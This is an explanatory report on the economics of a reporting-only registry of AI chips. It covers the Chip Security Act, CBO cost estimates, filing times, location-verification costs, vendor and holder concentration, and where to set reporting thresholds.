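# Economic effects of reporting-only registration of AI chips

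## What is a reporting-only registry of AI chips, and what would it record?

A reporting-only registry of AI chips is an official record of who sells, owns or holds the processors that run large AI models. Some versions also record where the processors are. Companies send in notices, but the registry itself does not limit the sale or use of the chips. Researchers set out the idea in early 2024, and by December 2026 the US Congress was preparing to vote on a defence bill with related but stricter provisions.

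The economic questions are what the record-keeping costs, whether it slows innovation or drives customers to other suppliers, and what changes if a government later uses the records to enforce new limits. Nobody has evaluated a working national registry of this kind. The evidence consists of official cost estimates, bills, technical studies and experience with other reporting rules. Any conclusion drawn from those other rules is an inference.

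### The chips and the companies that handle them

An AI chip here means a processor designed to train or run large AI models in data centres. The best-known examples are Nvidia's data-centre GPUs (graphics processing units, first developed for drawing images). *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) uses the term in much the same way, for high-end, data-centre-grade chips aimed at AI. This definition excludes the chips in laptops, phones and games consoles. Large-scale AI work often takes thousands of AI chips in a single data centre.

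Very few companies design AI chips. *Evaluating an AI Chip Registration Policy*, written by Deric Cheng for the research organisation Convergence Analysis in 2024, put the combined market share of Nvidia and AMD above 95%. Cheng noted that most other designers keep their chips and sell cloud access to them. Contract manufacturers such as Taiwan's TSMC fabricate the chips, and server builders and distributors sell them on, often across borders. One example, from Martin's *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026), is International Computer Concepts, an Illinois partner of Nvidia with a hub in Malaysia. The holder, at the end of the chain, is the company or other body that owns or operates the chips. It may be a large cloud provider, an AI developer, a university, or a "neocloud", a company that rents out AI chips to outside customers.

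Export controls apply along this chain. They require government permission before listed goods go to certain countries or users, and in the United States the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the Commerce Department, administers them. They can cover the use of a chip as well as its sale. *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026) reports that, since 19 November 2026, a BIS rule has required data centres abroad to have a US licence to supply companies headquartered in China with more than 12 million points of computing power, measured on a processing-performance scale.

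The controls have a persistent weakness that officials call diversion, in which a chip goes lawfully to one country and then moves to a country or user that the controls do not allow. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged to senators on 3 December 2026 that smugglers bring computers with Nvidia chips into China. The main practical argument for a registry is that a licence covers a declared buyer and destination, but officials need a further record to know where the chip is a year later.

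### One chip's path through a registry

No government runs the full sequence that follows. It is a composite of what the various proposals would collect.

When a chip leaves the production line, its designer files the chip's serial number, model and performance. Officials need the performance figure to apply the threshold, which is the level of chip performance or the number of chips above which reporting is required. The designer then sells the chip to a server builder, and the registry records the first owner, the date and the delivery address. The server builder mounts the chip in a machine with seven others and sells the machine to a neocloud in Malaysia. That sale requires a transfer report, a notice to the registry that a chip has changed owner or holder. If seller and buyer must both file, officials can compare the two notices and investigate any mismatch, though this doubles the paperwork.

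Eighteen months later the neocloud moves the machine to a second data centre. The owner has not changed, so no transfer report is due, but the registry entry will be wrong unless the location is updated. Officials can take the holder's word for the new address or ask for location verification, a check that the chip is where its holder says. An inspector can visit and read the serial numbers off the racks, a company that officials trust can attest that the chips are still there, or a server at a known place can send the chip a coded challenge and time the reply. Light travels about 200 kilometres through optical fibre in a millisecond, so if the signal goes out and back within two milliseconds, the chip is at most about 200 kilometres away. Network delays lengthen the reply time and widen the area where the chip could be, but using servers in several places narrows it.

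Timing a chip's reply can locate it to within about 20 miles at best, according to an estimate from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology reported in Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). Neighbouring data centres can easily be closer together than that. The timing also doesn't reveal who is using the chip. A customer in another country can rent it over the internet while it sits in its registered rack, so a registry that lists only holders will miss that customer.

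The last entry records decommissioning, when the holder scraps the chip and the registry closes its file. A holder could report a working chip as destroyed and then sell it, so a registry meant to catch diversion would probably need proof of destruction as well as a notice.

### Three designs

A government could adopt only part of this sequence. The lightest design is manufacturer registration, in which only the companies that design and sell the chips file reports, once for each chip. Cheng judged in 2024 that US officials could run it by dealing with two or three American vendors, including Nvidia and AMD. A chip's entry would go out of date when the chip was first resold, but officials would still learn how many chips exist and who first bought them, and each chip would have an identifier that later reports could cite.

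Transfer reporting tracks each chip from owner to owner, so every reseller and holder has to file, not just a handful of vendors. Many of these filers are outside the country that keeps the registry. American organisations already have to report transfers of some military goods, but Cheng found no US precedent for enforcing such reports on a deal between two foreign organisations. Cheng proposed expanding the Foreign Direct Product Rule, which extends US export controls to certain goods made abroad with American technology. Foreign companies that failed to report would risk losing access to American supply chains, including future AI chips. Cheng expected substantial objections from US allies.

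Location reporting adds where the chip is, whether or not anyone sells it. Nvidia already runs a private version through its Fleet Intelligence software, which lets customers prove the identity and location of their chips. The records are used in BIS audits. *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the software covered more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs by 30 November 2026, when Nvidia announced that neoclouds outside the US would have to use it. Voltgrid News points out that this makes software that was optional for those customers a condition of buying. Nvidia gave no start date and did not say what share of its chips the 100,000 represents.

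A registry is reporting-only if a deal can go ahead whether or not an official reads the filing, and the only offence is to file late, falsely or not at all. Under manufacturer registration, Nvidia could still sell a registered chip to anyone it could lawfully have sold to before. Under transfer reporting, a reseller would not need approval for the buyer. Under location reporting, a holder could move a chip anywhere existing export controls allow, and the chip would keep working there. A location rule is no longer reporting-only if it makes chips shut down outside an approved area, or if it requires suppliers to withhold the next shipment from a holder whose filings are incomplete.

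Penalties can make a reporting requirement hard to distinguish from a restriction. Cheng's version of transfer reporting doesn't restrict anyone who files, but the penalty for not filing is exclusion from the American supply chain, which is about as severe a restriction as an AI company can face.

### The proposal and its verdict

Sastry and eighteen co-authors from OpenAI, universities and research institutes included an "International AI chip registry" in a list of possible policies for governing AI through computing power. They argued that chips are easier to govern than data and algorithms, which are easy to copy and share, because chips are physical objects that officials can count and that come from a very concentrated supply chain. They placed the registry among policies that give governments visibility, meaning the ability to track and assess the development and use of advanced AI.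 Other policies on the list would change the allocation of computing power or help enforce rules. The enforcement group includes ways of enforcing compute caps, which are limits on the computing power that an organisation may hold or use. The co-authors disagreed about which of these policies would be desirable. They also warned that such measures could leak sensitive commercial information, and they advised governments to leave small-scale computing alone.

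Cheng, who described chip registration as "widely discussed, but little researched", proposed legislation directing BIS to register high-end AI chips when they are manufactured and to collect reports of transfers. The proposal also included more money for BIS, which Cheng considered severely underfunded. Cheng did not expect the government to require security features built into the chip, which would be hard to implement and could probably be bypassed.

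Cheng concluded that a registry would do very little harm to AI innovation overall or to the competitive position of Western firms. Because it contains no specific restrictions, it "would not independently reduce innovation". However, Cheng expected that Chinese and China-affiliated AI organisations would probably become less competitive, since the US would enforce its existing controls better. The registry would also make it more feasible to introduce new limits on owning, moving or using chips that rely on registry records for enforcement. Cheng's example is a limit on the computing power available to an organisation.

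This verdict needs testing because it is less secure than it looks. A rule that forbids nothing cannot by itself stop anyone from building a model. But it can change what companies do if the direct cost (the money and staff time spent setting up, filing, checking and administering the registry) is large enough, or if foreign buyers dislike appearing on an American list. The word "independently" also limits the verdict to the registry itself, leaving out restrictions that might follow. Companies may well take those into account when they decide where to build a data centre or whose chips to buy.

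### The Chip Security Act

The US text closest to a registry is the Chip Security Act, which members of Congress introduced in May 2025 to stop the smuggling of advanced AI chips to China. An early draft, which the U.S. House of Representatives (2025) published that August, also included an argument that the Act could benefit trade, because officials who could detect smuggling more easily could relax export controls and allow larger shipments to more partner countries. Cheng had thought in 2024 that a registry would most likely come by executive order, because Congress was gridlocked.

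*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), a version of the Act dated 28 June, contains a short provision that resembles a registry. It would allow the Secretary of Commerce to keep a record of covered chips, with the location and current end-user of each one. To fill the record, the Secretary could require information from anyone involved in the design, manufacture, sale, physical security, distribution, export or licensed transfer of a chip bound for a foreign country. The Secretary could also verify who owns an exported chip and where it is. The Secretary would not have to use these powers, so Commerce could administer the rest of the Act without creating a registry.

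The June text does not direct Commerce to apply any requirement to chips inside the United States, so the register would also omit the computing power that American companies hold at home. It would cover exports of data-centre chips, and computers containing them, that fall under existing export-control classifications, but not ordinary central processors or network-switch chips. The amendment does not have its own definition of "end-user", so there is some doubt about whether the register would include a neocloud's rental customers.

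If the Act stopped there, it would be a mixture of transfer and location reporting for exported chips. It is not a pure case, because exporters would have to do more than report. Within a year of enactment Commerce would have to require a "chip security mechanism" for every covered chip that goes abroad or changes hands there, so that officials can verify whether someone has diverted it. The permitted mechanisms include:

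- periodic audits or inventories at the approved destination;
- periodic attestations that no chip is missing, from a company with headquarters in the US or another body that Commerce considers reliable;
- timed signals between the chip and a trusted server.

Commerce may accept other methods that give it "significant confidence" and may set different requirements for different regions and companies. A breach of the Act would count as a breach of US export-control law. Exporting a chip would therefore require meeting a condition, however light, that a reporting-only registry would not impose.

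How burdensome the condition is depends on which option Commerce chooses. For attestation, Commerce must be satisfied that the company keeps continuous control over the operation, repair and disposal of the chips. This requirement would suit an American cloud company running its own data centre abroad far better than a distributor. For audits, Rehman (2026) objected in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that holders who can predict a "periodic" visit can move incriminating equipment before the auditors arrive. The same objection applies to any registry that relies on scheduled inspections.

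In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the Act's tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, later said that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him the company could implement them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to requests for comment, so the claim rests on Foster's account. Two weeks later, the company decided to make Fleet Intelligence compulsory for some customers, which makes the claim more plausible.

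The Act is therefore a limited guide to the economics of a registry. It requires more work per exported chip than a bare record would, so an estimate of its cost probably overstates the cost of registering that chip. But it leaves out every chip inside the United States, and a national registry that included them would have many more entries. The June text also contains a waiver for cases of undue harm to US competitiveness, and a clause against reading it as an order to install kill switches.

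In July 2026 lawmakers moved to add the Act and two other export-control bills aimed at China to the annual defence bill, and Beijing denounced the step, according to *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026). Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so lawmakers often attach measures to it that might stall on their own. The bill's text, *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (Rogers, 2026), appeared on 8 December. It runs to more than 4,000 pages and includes new requirements for businesses to track their chips, according to *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026). *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026), a summary of a Bloomberg report, lists the Chip Security Act among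 the bill's contents.

The tracking requirements were not law as of 8 December. The House had not yet voted when the text came out, though a vote was possible within the week. Negotiators had already softened at least one of the companion bills, and the December text may not include the record-keeping power from the June amendment in its original form.

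## What would a registry cost governments and companies?

The direct cost of a registry has a public part, which is building and running it, and a private part, which is supplying it with records. For one year the sum is:

direct cost = S + V + (N × r × h × w) + L + G

- S is one year's share of the set-up cost: the database, the filing website and their security.
- V is vendor filings, meaning what chip designers and sellers spend on reporting the chips they sell.
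- N × r × h × w is holder filings: the number of holders, times the reports each one files in a year, times the hours per report, times the cost of an hour of staff time.
- L is location checks.
- G is the government staff who write the rules, chase late filers and investigate records that don't match.

Under transfer reporting, N × r becomes the number of sales, or twice that number if buyer and seller must both file. L is close to zero if officials accept the holder's stated address without checking it. Otherwise, L is roughly the number of servers that time the chips' replies multiplied by the yearly cost of each server, plus the number of inspections multiplied by the cost of each inspection.

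The formula includes only money and staff time. It leaves out sales lost when the paperwork deters buyers, because those are not a direct cost. Each published estimate covers one or two of the five terms, and nobody seems to have estimated all five together.

### The official estimate for the Chip Security Act

The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), dated 1 May, is the nearest thing to an official estimate of a registry's cost. The office (CBO), which estimates the cost of bills for Congress, assessed the version of the Act that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved on 26 March, before the June amendment.

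CBO expected the Act to create enough extra work at BIS for ten full-time employees, who would finish the regulations, process licence applications, look for unlicensed exporters and write reports to Congress. They would cost an average of $240,000 each per year, or $12 million in total over 2026–2031: $1 million in 2026, $2 million in each of the next four years and $3 million in 2031. Congress would still have to appropriate the money. CBO also expected BIS to refuse more licences, so more people would be penalised for breaking export law. It expected so few extra cases that the effect on federal revenue and on automatic spending would stay under $500,000 through 2036.

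All $12 million is staff compensation, so the estimate covers only G in the formula and leaves out a database, inspectors' travel and a network of servers. It could be too high for a reporting-only registry, which would not need staff to process licence applications. It could also be too low, because ten people would be a small team to follow up mismatched transfer reports from the whole American market.

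For companies, CBO estimated only whether costs would exceed a threshold. The Unfunded Mandates Reform Act requires it to tell Congress whether a bill would force private companies to spend more than a set amount in a year, which is $214 million for 2026. The Chip Security Act would require companies that help to produce, sell or transfer AI chips but don't need a licence to give the Commerce Department information on request. CBO expected that they would have the information readily available and that the cost would not exceed the threshold. It did not say how far below the threshold the cost would be, so $1 million and $200 million are both consistent with its estimate.

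At CBO's rate for BIS staff, the $214 million threshold would pay about 890 people to work full time for a year answering Commerce's requests. A market with so few chip designers seems unlikely to need that many. CBO's reasoning is more convincing for designers and first sellers, who know what they shipped and to whom, than for a company several resales down the chain, which may never have recorded the serial numbers of the chips in its racks.

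The biggest gap in the estimate is the cost of audits, attestations and location signals for exporters who do need a licence. These requirements make up most of the Act's burden on those exporters, but the $214 million excludes them. BIS is free to refuse a licence, so CBO treats a new condition on getting or keeping one as part of the terms of a permission rather than as a mandate. CBO excluded the costs because of this legal definition and made no finding that they are small.

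A pure registry's reporting duty would probably count as a mandate because it would not be tied to a licence. CBO would then have to estimate the filing costs that it could set aside here.

According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's summary, the 19 November rule on data centres that serve Chinese companies also extends the licence requirement for advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand. More exporters now need a licence, so more of the Act's burden would fall where CBO does not count it. The rule exempts shipments to qualifying companies headquartered in the United States if the exporter reports them, which is close to the reporting-only idea. Companies can comment on the rule until 19 January 2027, and their comments may include actual figures on what such reports cost.

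### How long a filing takes

The holders' bill depends heavily on h, the hours per report. The nearest official numbers come from export paperwork. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), a January rule that eased the licensing of chips such as Nvidia's H200 for China, gives standard times for several filings:

- under 1 minute for keeping records for five years;
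- 3 minutes for an electronic export record;
- 5 minutes for a filing about a licence exception;
- 29.7 minutes for a licence application.

These times probably understate the work. An applicant under the January rule must state how many of the chips it has shipped to American customers and show that US supply is sufficient. It must also describe how the buyer will screen remote users, and have an independent American laboratory test the chips before export. All this would take more than half an hour, so the estimates appear to cover only filling in the form, not gathering the information for it. BIS's figures are also inconsistent, since it expected 100 more applications a year and put the extra work at 28.3 hours, but 100 applications at 29.7 minutes each would take 49.5 hours.

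A transfer report would require far less information than a licence application, so it should take closer to the three minutes needed for the export record. This is an inference from forms that serve another purpose.

Suppose a registry has 1,000 holders that each report four times a year, and an hour of staff time costs $120 (CBO's $240,000 divided by a 2,000-hour working year). At three minutes a report, the holders together spend $24,000 a year. At half an hour, they spend $240,000. If each report takes 40 hours because someone has to inspect the racks and reconcile the serial numbers, they spend $19.2 million. The numbers of holders and reports are illustrative assumptions, but the 800-fold spread comes entirely from h, the hours spent on each report. An official estimating a registry's cost could learn more by timing a few dozen trial filings than by refining any other term in the holders'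 costs.

### The 2024 proposal for large clusters

BIS has proposed a reporting duty for holders inside the United States once before, in a Federal Register (2024) notice of 11 September 2024. The proposal called for quarterly reports on large AI models and computing clusters, information that an executive order of October 2023 had required the Commerce Department to collect. The duty did not depend on an export licence because BIS relied on the Defense Production Act, which lets the president demand information about industries that matter to national defence.

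The proposed BIS rule would have required anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large enough computing cluster to report its existence, location and total computing power. Each report would have covered the past quarter and plans for the next six months. Akin Gump's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters* (2024) gives the threshold as 10^20 operations a second, or 100 exaflops, in a cluster with network links of at least 300 gigabits a second. About 100,000 chips would reach that threshold if each performed 10^15 operations a second, roughly the speed of an Nvidia H100.

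That threshold would have kept N very small. As late as March 2025, the most powerful AI supercomputer was xAI's Colossus, with about 200,000 chips, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025). The filing rate, r, would have been four a year. A company that no longer met the threshold would have had to keep filing until it had sent seven quarterly reports stating that nothing had changed, so one qualifying quarter would have meant at least eight filings over two years. But companies that had fully answered the compulsory survey BIS sent to AI developers in January 2024 would have had to report only what was new.

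The hours per report are harder to judge because the proposal combined two very different tasks. A company that built a cluster can easily state where the cluster is and how fast it runs. If the company also developed AI models above a certain size, it would have had to describe its security measures, say who owned the trained models and hand over safety test results. An hours figure for the whole proposal would overstate the time a chip registry alone would take.

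Under the proposal, one filing would have covered a whole cluster, so even a slow report would have cost little per chip. If a report took 100 hours at $120 an hour, it would cost $12,000, or 12 cents per chip for a cluster of 100,000 chips. A registry that follows individual chips from owner to owner could not spread the cost of each filing over so many chips, so the proposal is a better guide to the cost of registering large holders than to the cost of full transfer reporting.

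AGORA, an archive of AI policy, lists the proposal, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), as neither enacted nor finalised. President Trump revoked the executive order behind it in January 2025. No company filed a quarterly report under the proposal, so there is no record of actual spending.

### The cost of checking locations

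*Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, gives the lowest figure for location verification. It estimated that a software-only system would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. The system would measure how long chips take to reply to servers called landmarks, and the chips would probably need no new hardware.

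IAPS said that locating any chip anywhere in the world still posed unsolved problems. Checking only that a chip is not in a restricted country was easier, and IAPS advised chip designers to begin with the chips most at risk of diversion. It left the exact placement of the landmarks for later work and treated a central registry as a separate mechanism that would make cheating harder. The $1 million estimate is thus for a modest version of the system and excludes the cost of the records against which officials would compare a chip's location.

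Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* later cited the figure without some of that context, as the possible cost of rolling out a firmware update (a change to the low-level software that runs a device). The update may well be cheap. James Petrie of the Future of Life Institute, a former firmware engineer at Intel, said in AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) that it would not be much work for Nvidia, whose chips already have the necessary communication hardware. But someone would still have to run the landmarks and act on the results.

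CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, which Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen published in September 2026, is more cautious, concluding that location verification is possible at a "feasible but non-trivial cost". Most of the difference comes from scope. IAPS had in mind a first version that chip companies could try on some of their products, while CSET assessed a system for enforcing export controls. In CSET's system, an independent operator certified by BIS would run the landmarks, and inspectors would visit sites to investigate leads. A single body would be responsible for keeping an up-to-date record of where each chip is supposed to be, even after several resales. That amounts to running a location registry, so CSET's system includes much of S and G as well as L.

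The cost also depends on the size of the network. R Street Institute's *The Export Control Cascade Part 2*, a critical commentary by Mark Dalton from November 2026, cites a CSET range of 39 to 500 landmark servers. If renting and maintaining each server costs $2,000 a year (an assumed rate that neither think tank's estimate uses), the smallest network would cost $78,000 a year and the largest $1 million. Excluding staff costs, IAPS's budget would fund the smallest network for over a decade but the largest for less than a year.

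Better security may account for some of the remaining gap. According to Dalton, CSET compared three ways for a chip to sign its replies. Signing in ordinary software is the cheapest and least secure. Signing in hardware is the most secure, but it can't be added to chips that customers already own, so CSET recommended firmware as a compromise. Some export-controlled chips lack the secure enclave that the method relies on, so officials would need to inspect those chips or check them some other way.

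Physical inspections are an expensive way to check where chips are. L. Feldgoise told Tavenner, in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, that CSET had simulated more than 10 million scenarios, each with a cost and an expected number of diverted chips found. In every scenario, inspections found no more diverted chips per dollar than timed signals. The result depends on the simulation's assumptions, but since it held in every run, it doesn't depend on just one or two of them. CSET would still use inspections to follow up suspicious readings, so their total cost would depend on how often the signals raise an alarm, including false ones. Video walkthroughs take fewer resources than visits, as IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* points out, but a dishonest chip holder could stage one or fake the footage with AI.

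Dalton objects that the estimates leave out the cost of security breaches. A new network path into the secure part of a chip could let attackers in, and the landmark servers would themselves be targets. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, another think tank, told AI Frontiers that timed signals would reveal nothing about what a customer does with the chip. Both points can be true, since a signal that carries no customer data still needs code that an attacker might exploit. A breach could cost far more than the servers, but nobody can usefully estimate how much yet. A registry that relies on written reports would avoid this risk, though it would still have a database to protect.

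### The cost per chip

CBO's $214 million threshold works out to roughly $31 per chip, based on a projection of 7 million Nvidia chips for 2025 (2 million of the Hopper generation and 5 million of its successor, Blackwell). The projection comes from Longterm Wiki, an online reference site that draws on data from the research group Epoch AI.

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* estimates that the hardware for Colossus cost $7 billion. That comes to $35,000 for each of its 200,000 chips, including a share of the other equipment. The $31 is about 0.09 percent of this. Other clusters will differ, but Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* also puts the price of a chip in the tens of thousands of dollars. At $20,000 a chip, the share would be about 0.15 percent.

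The $31 figure is an upper limit on what companies without a licence requirement would spend answering Commerce's requests, because it assumes that their spending reaches the threshold. It excludes the costs of licensed exporters, location checks and the registry's own computer system. The BIS staff in CBO's estimate would cost about $2 million a year, which would add roughly 30 cents per chip.

The sales figure is the weakest number in the calculation because it is a projection for the previous year and covers only Nvidia. Sales in 2026 are probably higher, which would lower the cost per chip. Epoch AI estimates that the total computing capacity of AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, although part of that growth comes from faster chips rather than more of them. The cost per chip would rise if the duty applied to only some chips, as it would under the Act, which covers exports.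 If one chip in ten bore the whole $214 million, the cost would be about $306 per chip, or 0.9 percent of $35,000.

The cost of vendor filings would fall within the same range even if companies handled them inefficiently. If a clerk spent three minutes typing in each of the 7 million chips, at $120 an hour, the bill would be $42 million, or $6 per chip. A designer with the serial numbers already in a database could send them in a single file for much less.

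Direct costs would have to total about $2.45 billion a year, more than eleven times the CBO threshold, to reach 1 percent of the price of all 7 million chips. Ordinary filing and a few hundred rented servers would cost far less. It is harder to rule out that licensed exporters' spending on audits and attestations could reach that total, because CBO had no reason to estimate that spending under its method.

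## When do the direct costs stay small?

A reporting-only registry is cheap when few organisations file and each filing takes minutes. Seven conditions help to keep it that way:

- few companies design and sell the chips;
- the threshold leaves out consumer hardware;
- filers already hold the data that the registry asks for;
- chips seldom change hands after the first sale;
- reports follow events, such as a sale, rather than the calendar;
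- every filer uses the same format;
- the rules say clearly whether a cloud customer counts as a holder.

The conditions that keep direct costs small aren't equally important. A badly drawn threshold or a vague rule on cloud customers can increase the number of filers from a thousand to a million, while a few extra vendors would hardly change the total cost.

### How many vendors are there now?

In a 2024 piece for Convergence Analysis, Cheng argued that two or three vendors would be enough because Nvidia and AMD had 95 percent of the market. That figure covered chips sold to customers, so it left out most of the chips that cloud companies design for their own data centres.

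Epoch AI estimates that in the first quarter of 2024, just before Cheng's report came out, the five largest designers shipped about 1.75 million chips. Nvidia and AMD accounted for only 43 percent of those chips but about 68 percent of the new computing power, because their chips were faster than average. Most of the rest came from Google and Amazon, which kept their chips rather than selling them. Without those two companies, Nvidia and AMD's share of computing power rises to 93 percent, and the remainder is Huawei's. Cheng's figure was therefore about right for the open market but far too high for all AI chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* describes the Amazon numbers as its least certain estimates.

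Custom chips, which cloud companies design themselves, have since become more important. TrendForce (2025), a market research firm, put Nvidia's share of the AI chip market at about 70 percent for 2025 and expected it to fall gradually. TrendForce's *NVIDIA Expands Product Portfolio to Address AI Training and Inference* (2026) forecast that servers with custom chips would make up 27.8 percent of AI server shipments in 2026 and nearly 40 percent by 2030. Shipments of Google's custom chip, the TPU, are growing especially fast. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, Google's manufacturing partner Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, about 65 percent more than in the previous quarter.

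Some of these chips are no longer in-house products either. TrendForce (2026) noted in January that Google was selling more TPUs to outside clients such as the AI developer Anthropic. Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, said shipments of TPUs for Anthropic and of custom chips for OpenAI and Meta were all increasing, according to Constellation Research's *Broadcom reports strong Q3, sees AI chip revenue accelerating in Q4*.

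A US registry would now need reports from Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon and a handful of companies with newer designs, rather than from only two or three vendors. The direct costs would still be small. If 20 companies each spent $500,000 a year on reporting and together made 7 million chips a year, the total would be $10 million a year, or about $1.43 per chip.

The bigger risk is incomplete coverage. If the duty to report begins with a sale, Google can make a TPU and install it in its own building without reporting it. The duty would have to begin when a chip leaves the factory or enters service. Officials could check designers' totals against production records from TSMC, which fabricates nearly all leading AI chips, but they would need Taiwan's cooperation. They still could not check Huawei's chips, which come from a separate manufacturing chain. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei accounted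 for roughly 6 percent of chips in 2025.

In-house chips do have one advantage for a registry. The designer is also the first holder, so there is no first sale to report.

### Why resale is expensive

Manufacturer registration is cheap because only the designers file, while transfer reporting adds filers at every step down the chain. Suppose a designer sells to 10 server builders, each server builder supplies 10 distributors, and each distributor supplies 10 holders. Transfer reporting would then require 1,111 filers instead of one. If every holder later sells its old chips to two new buyers, another 2,000 organisations have to learn the rules.

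A single transfer report can cover a whole shipment, so the paperwork grows with the number of deals rather than the number of chips. But resellers tend to split shipments into smaller ones, and the last sellers in the chain often have the least staff for compliance. Cross-border sales add to the cost because a foreign reseller may need a lawyer to work out whether it has to report. Officials also have few ways to make that reseller answer a letter unless US rules reach further abroad, as Cheng proposed.

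Errors also accumulate with each sale. If filers report each sale correctly 95 percent of the time and mistakes are independent, about 81 percent of chips will have a complete record after four sales. Officials would have to trace the other 19 percent or accept that the register is wrong about them.

For now, ownership is concentrated enough to limit the direct costs. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Google alone held roughly a quarter (Epoch AI, *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*, 2026). A registry that collected reports from these five would cover most of that computing power with very little paperwork.

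The direct costs for the remaining 29 percent are much harder to estimate. Epoch AI has no comprehensive breakdown of who owns it, so nobody outside the industry can say how many owners would have to file. According to its review of Nvidia's disclosures, the five largest customers supplied only slightly over half of data-centre revenue in the quarter ending January 2026, and other customers led the growth.

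Resale may become more common as today's chips age. Epoch AI found that the median time between a leading chip's release and the publication of the last frontier model trained on it was 3.9 years. Chips keep working after that, and a company that no longer needs them for its largest models may want to sell them. If chips from the 2024 and 2025 boom follow this pattern, many could reach the second-hand market around 2028 or 2029. A registry that seemed cheap in its first two years could then cost more as transfer reports from small buyers surge. That date is a guess, since large cloud companies may keep their old chips and use them for lighter work.

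### Where to draw the line

A threshold based only on performance goes out of date quickly. Epoch AI estimates that performance per chip has grown about 1.6-fold a year since 2015. Suppose a government sets the threshold at the speed of a current data-centre chip, and a good gaming card is a fifth as fast. If gaming cards improve at the same rate, they will reach the threshold in about three and a half years. Shops and households would then have to file, or the government would have to stop enforcing the rule against them.

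Thresholds for whole clusters have the same weakness. In 2024, BIS proposed one that would have taken about 100,000 Nvidia H100s to reach. If chip performance grows 1.6-fold a year, about 9,500 new chips would be enough after five years. A rule written for a few giant sites would then cover many ordinary commercial data centres.

Raising the threshold every year avoids this but leaves out older chips. Those chips still work, and owners can use many of them together. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, consider leaving out sites with only a few AI chips but warn that inspectors may have to monitor even relatively small data centres, because several sites can contribute to the same large training run. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, reaches a similar conclusion about size thresholds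 and recommends that registration rules take account of chip memory as well as speed.

Both papers are about enforcing limits on AI training, so they assume a determined opponent with a great deal of money. A registry can have more gaps if it is only meant to show roughly who holds how much computing power. If officials later use it to enforce a compute cap, those gaps become a problem, and closing them by covering small sites would sharply increase the number of filers. The right threshold therefore depends on what the records are for, and a government that doesn't decide this may end up paying for the stricter version.

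Chips made before a registry starts should soon make up a small share of total computing power. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the total stock grows at that rate, the older chips will make up about 16 percent of computing power two years after the registry starts, even if none of them wears out. But there will still be just as many of them to register, and designers had shipped roughly 20 million AI chips by late 2025. Asking current holders for a single inventory would cover many of these chips, though that filing would be unusually slow.

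The simplest safeguard for consumers is to define covered chips by intended use as well as speed. Gaming cards would then stay outside the registry however fast they became. Sastry and colleagues recommend reviewing the controlled technologies periodically, which would let officials drop models that no longer matter. Officials could also publish a list of covered models, so that holders could look up a product name instead of calculating the chip's performance. Workstation cards would be harder to classify because they are sold for desktop computers but can also be used in servers.

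### What to ask for, and how often

Designers already give their chips an identity at the factory. Infineon, a German chipmaker, loads a cryptographic key into its devices so that customers can confirm the devices' origin, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips*. In 2020 the company also studied adding location tracking, which would have required final programming and testing in secure rooms at a subcontractor. That would have raised the cost of a $2 microcontroller to $5, so Infineon relied on the existing key.

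The comparison with AI chips is an inference, and the percentage doesn't apply to them. An extra $3 would be less than 0.01 percent of the roughly $35,000 cost per chip of a large AI cluster. Secure handling of a large AI system would presumably cost more than $3, though probably far less than 150 percent of its price. The Infineon case is more useful as a warning about the expense of changing a production process to create a record. While reporting a serial number that is already in a database costs almost nothing, reporting something that nobody measures can require new equipment, contracts and staff.

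Direct costs stay small for holders when the registry requires only information they already record. A data centre that insures and depreciates its machines will usually know how many it has and where they are, but it may record serial numbers only for whole servers, which hold several chips each. Holders would not have to open every machine if the registry accepted server serial numbers and let the server builder supply the matching chip numbers.

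Reports triggered by events suit small holders. A university that buys chips once every two years would file one report over that period, while a quarterly rule would require eight, seven of them with no changes to report. But a cloud company that receives new chips every week would file 52 event reports a year instead of four quarterly ones. The cheapest rule would let large holders combine a quarter's events in one report. Under event reporting, officials can't tell a holder with no news from one that has forgotten to file, though a short yearly confirmation would fix most of that problem.

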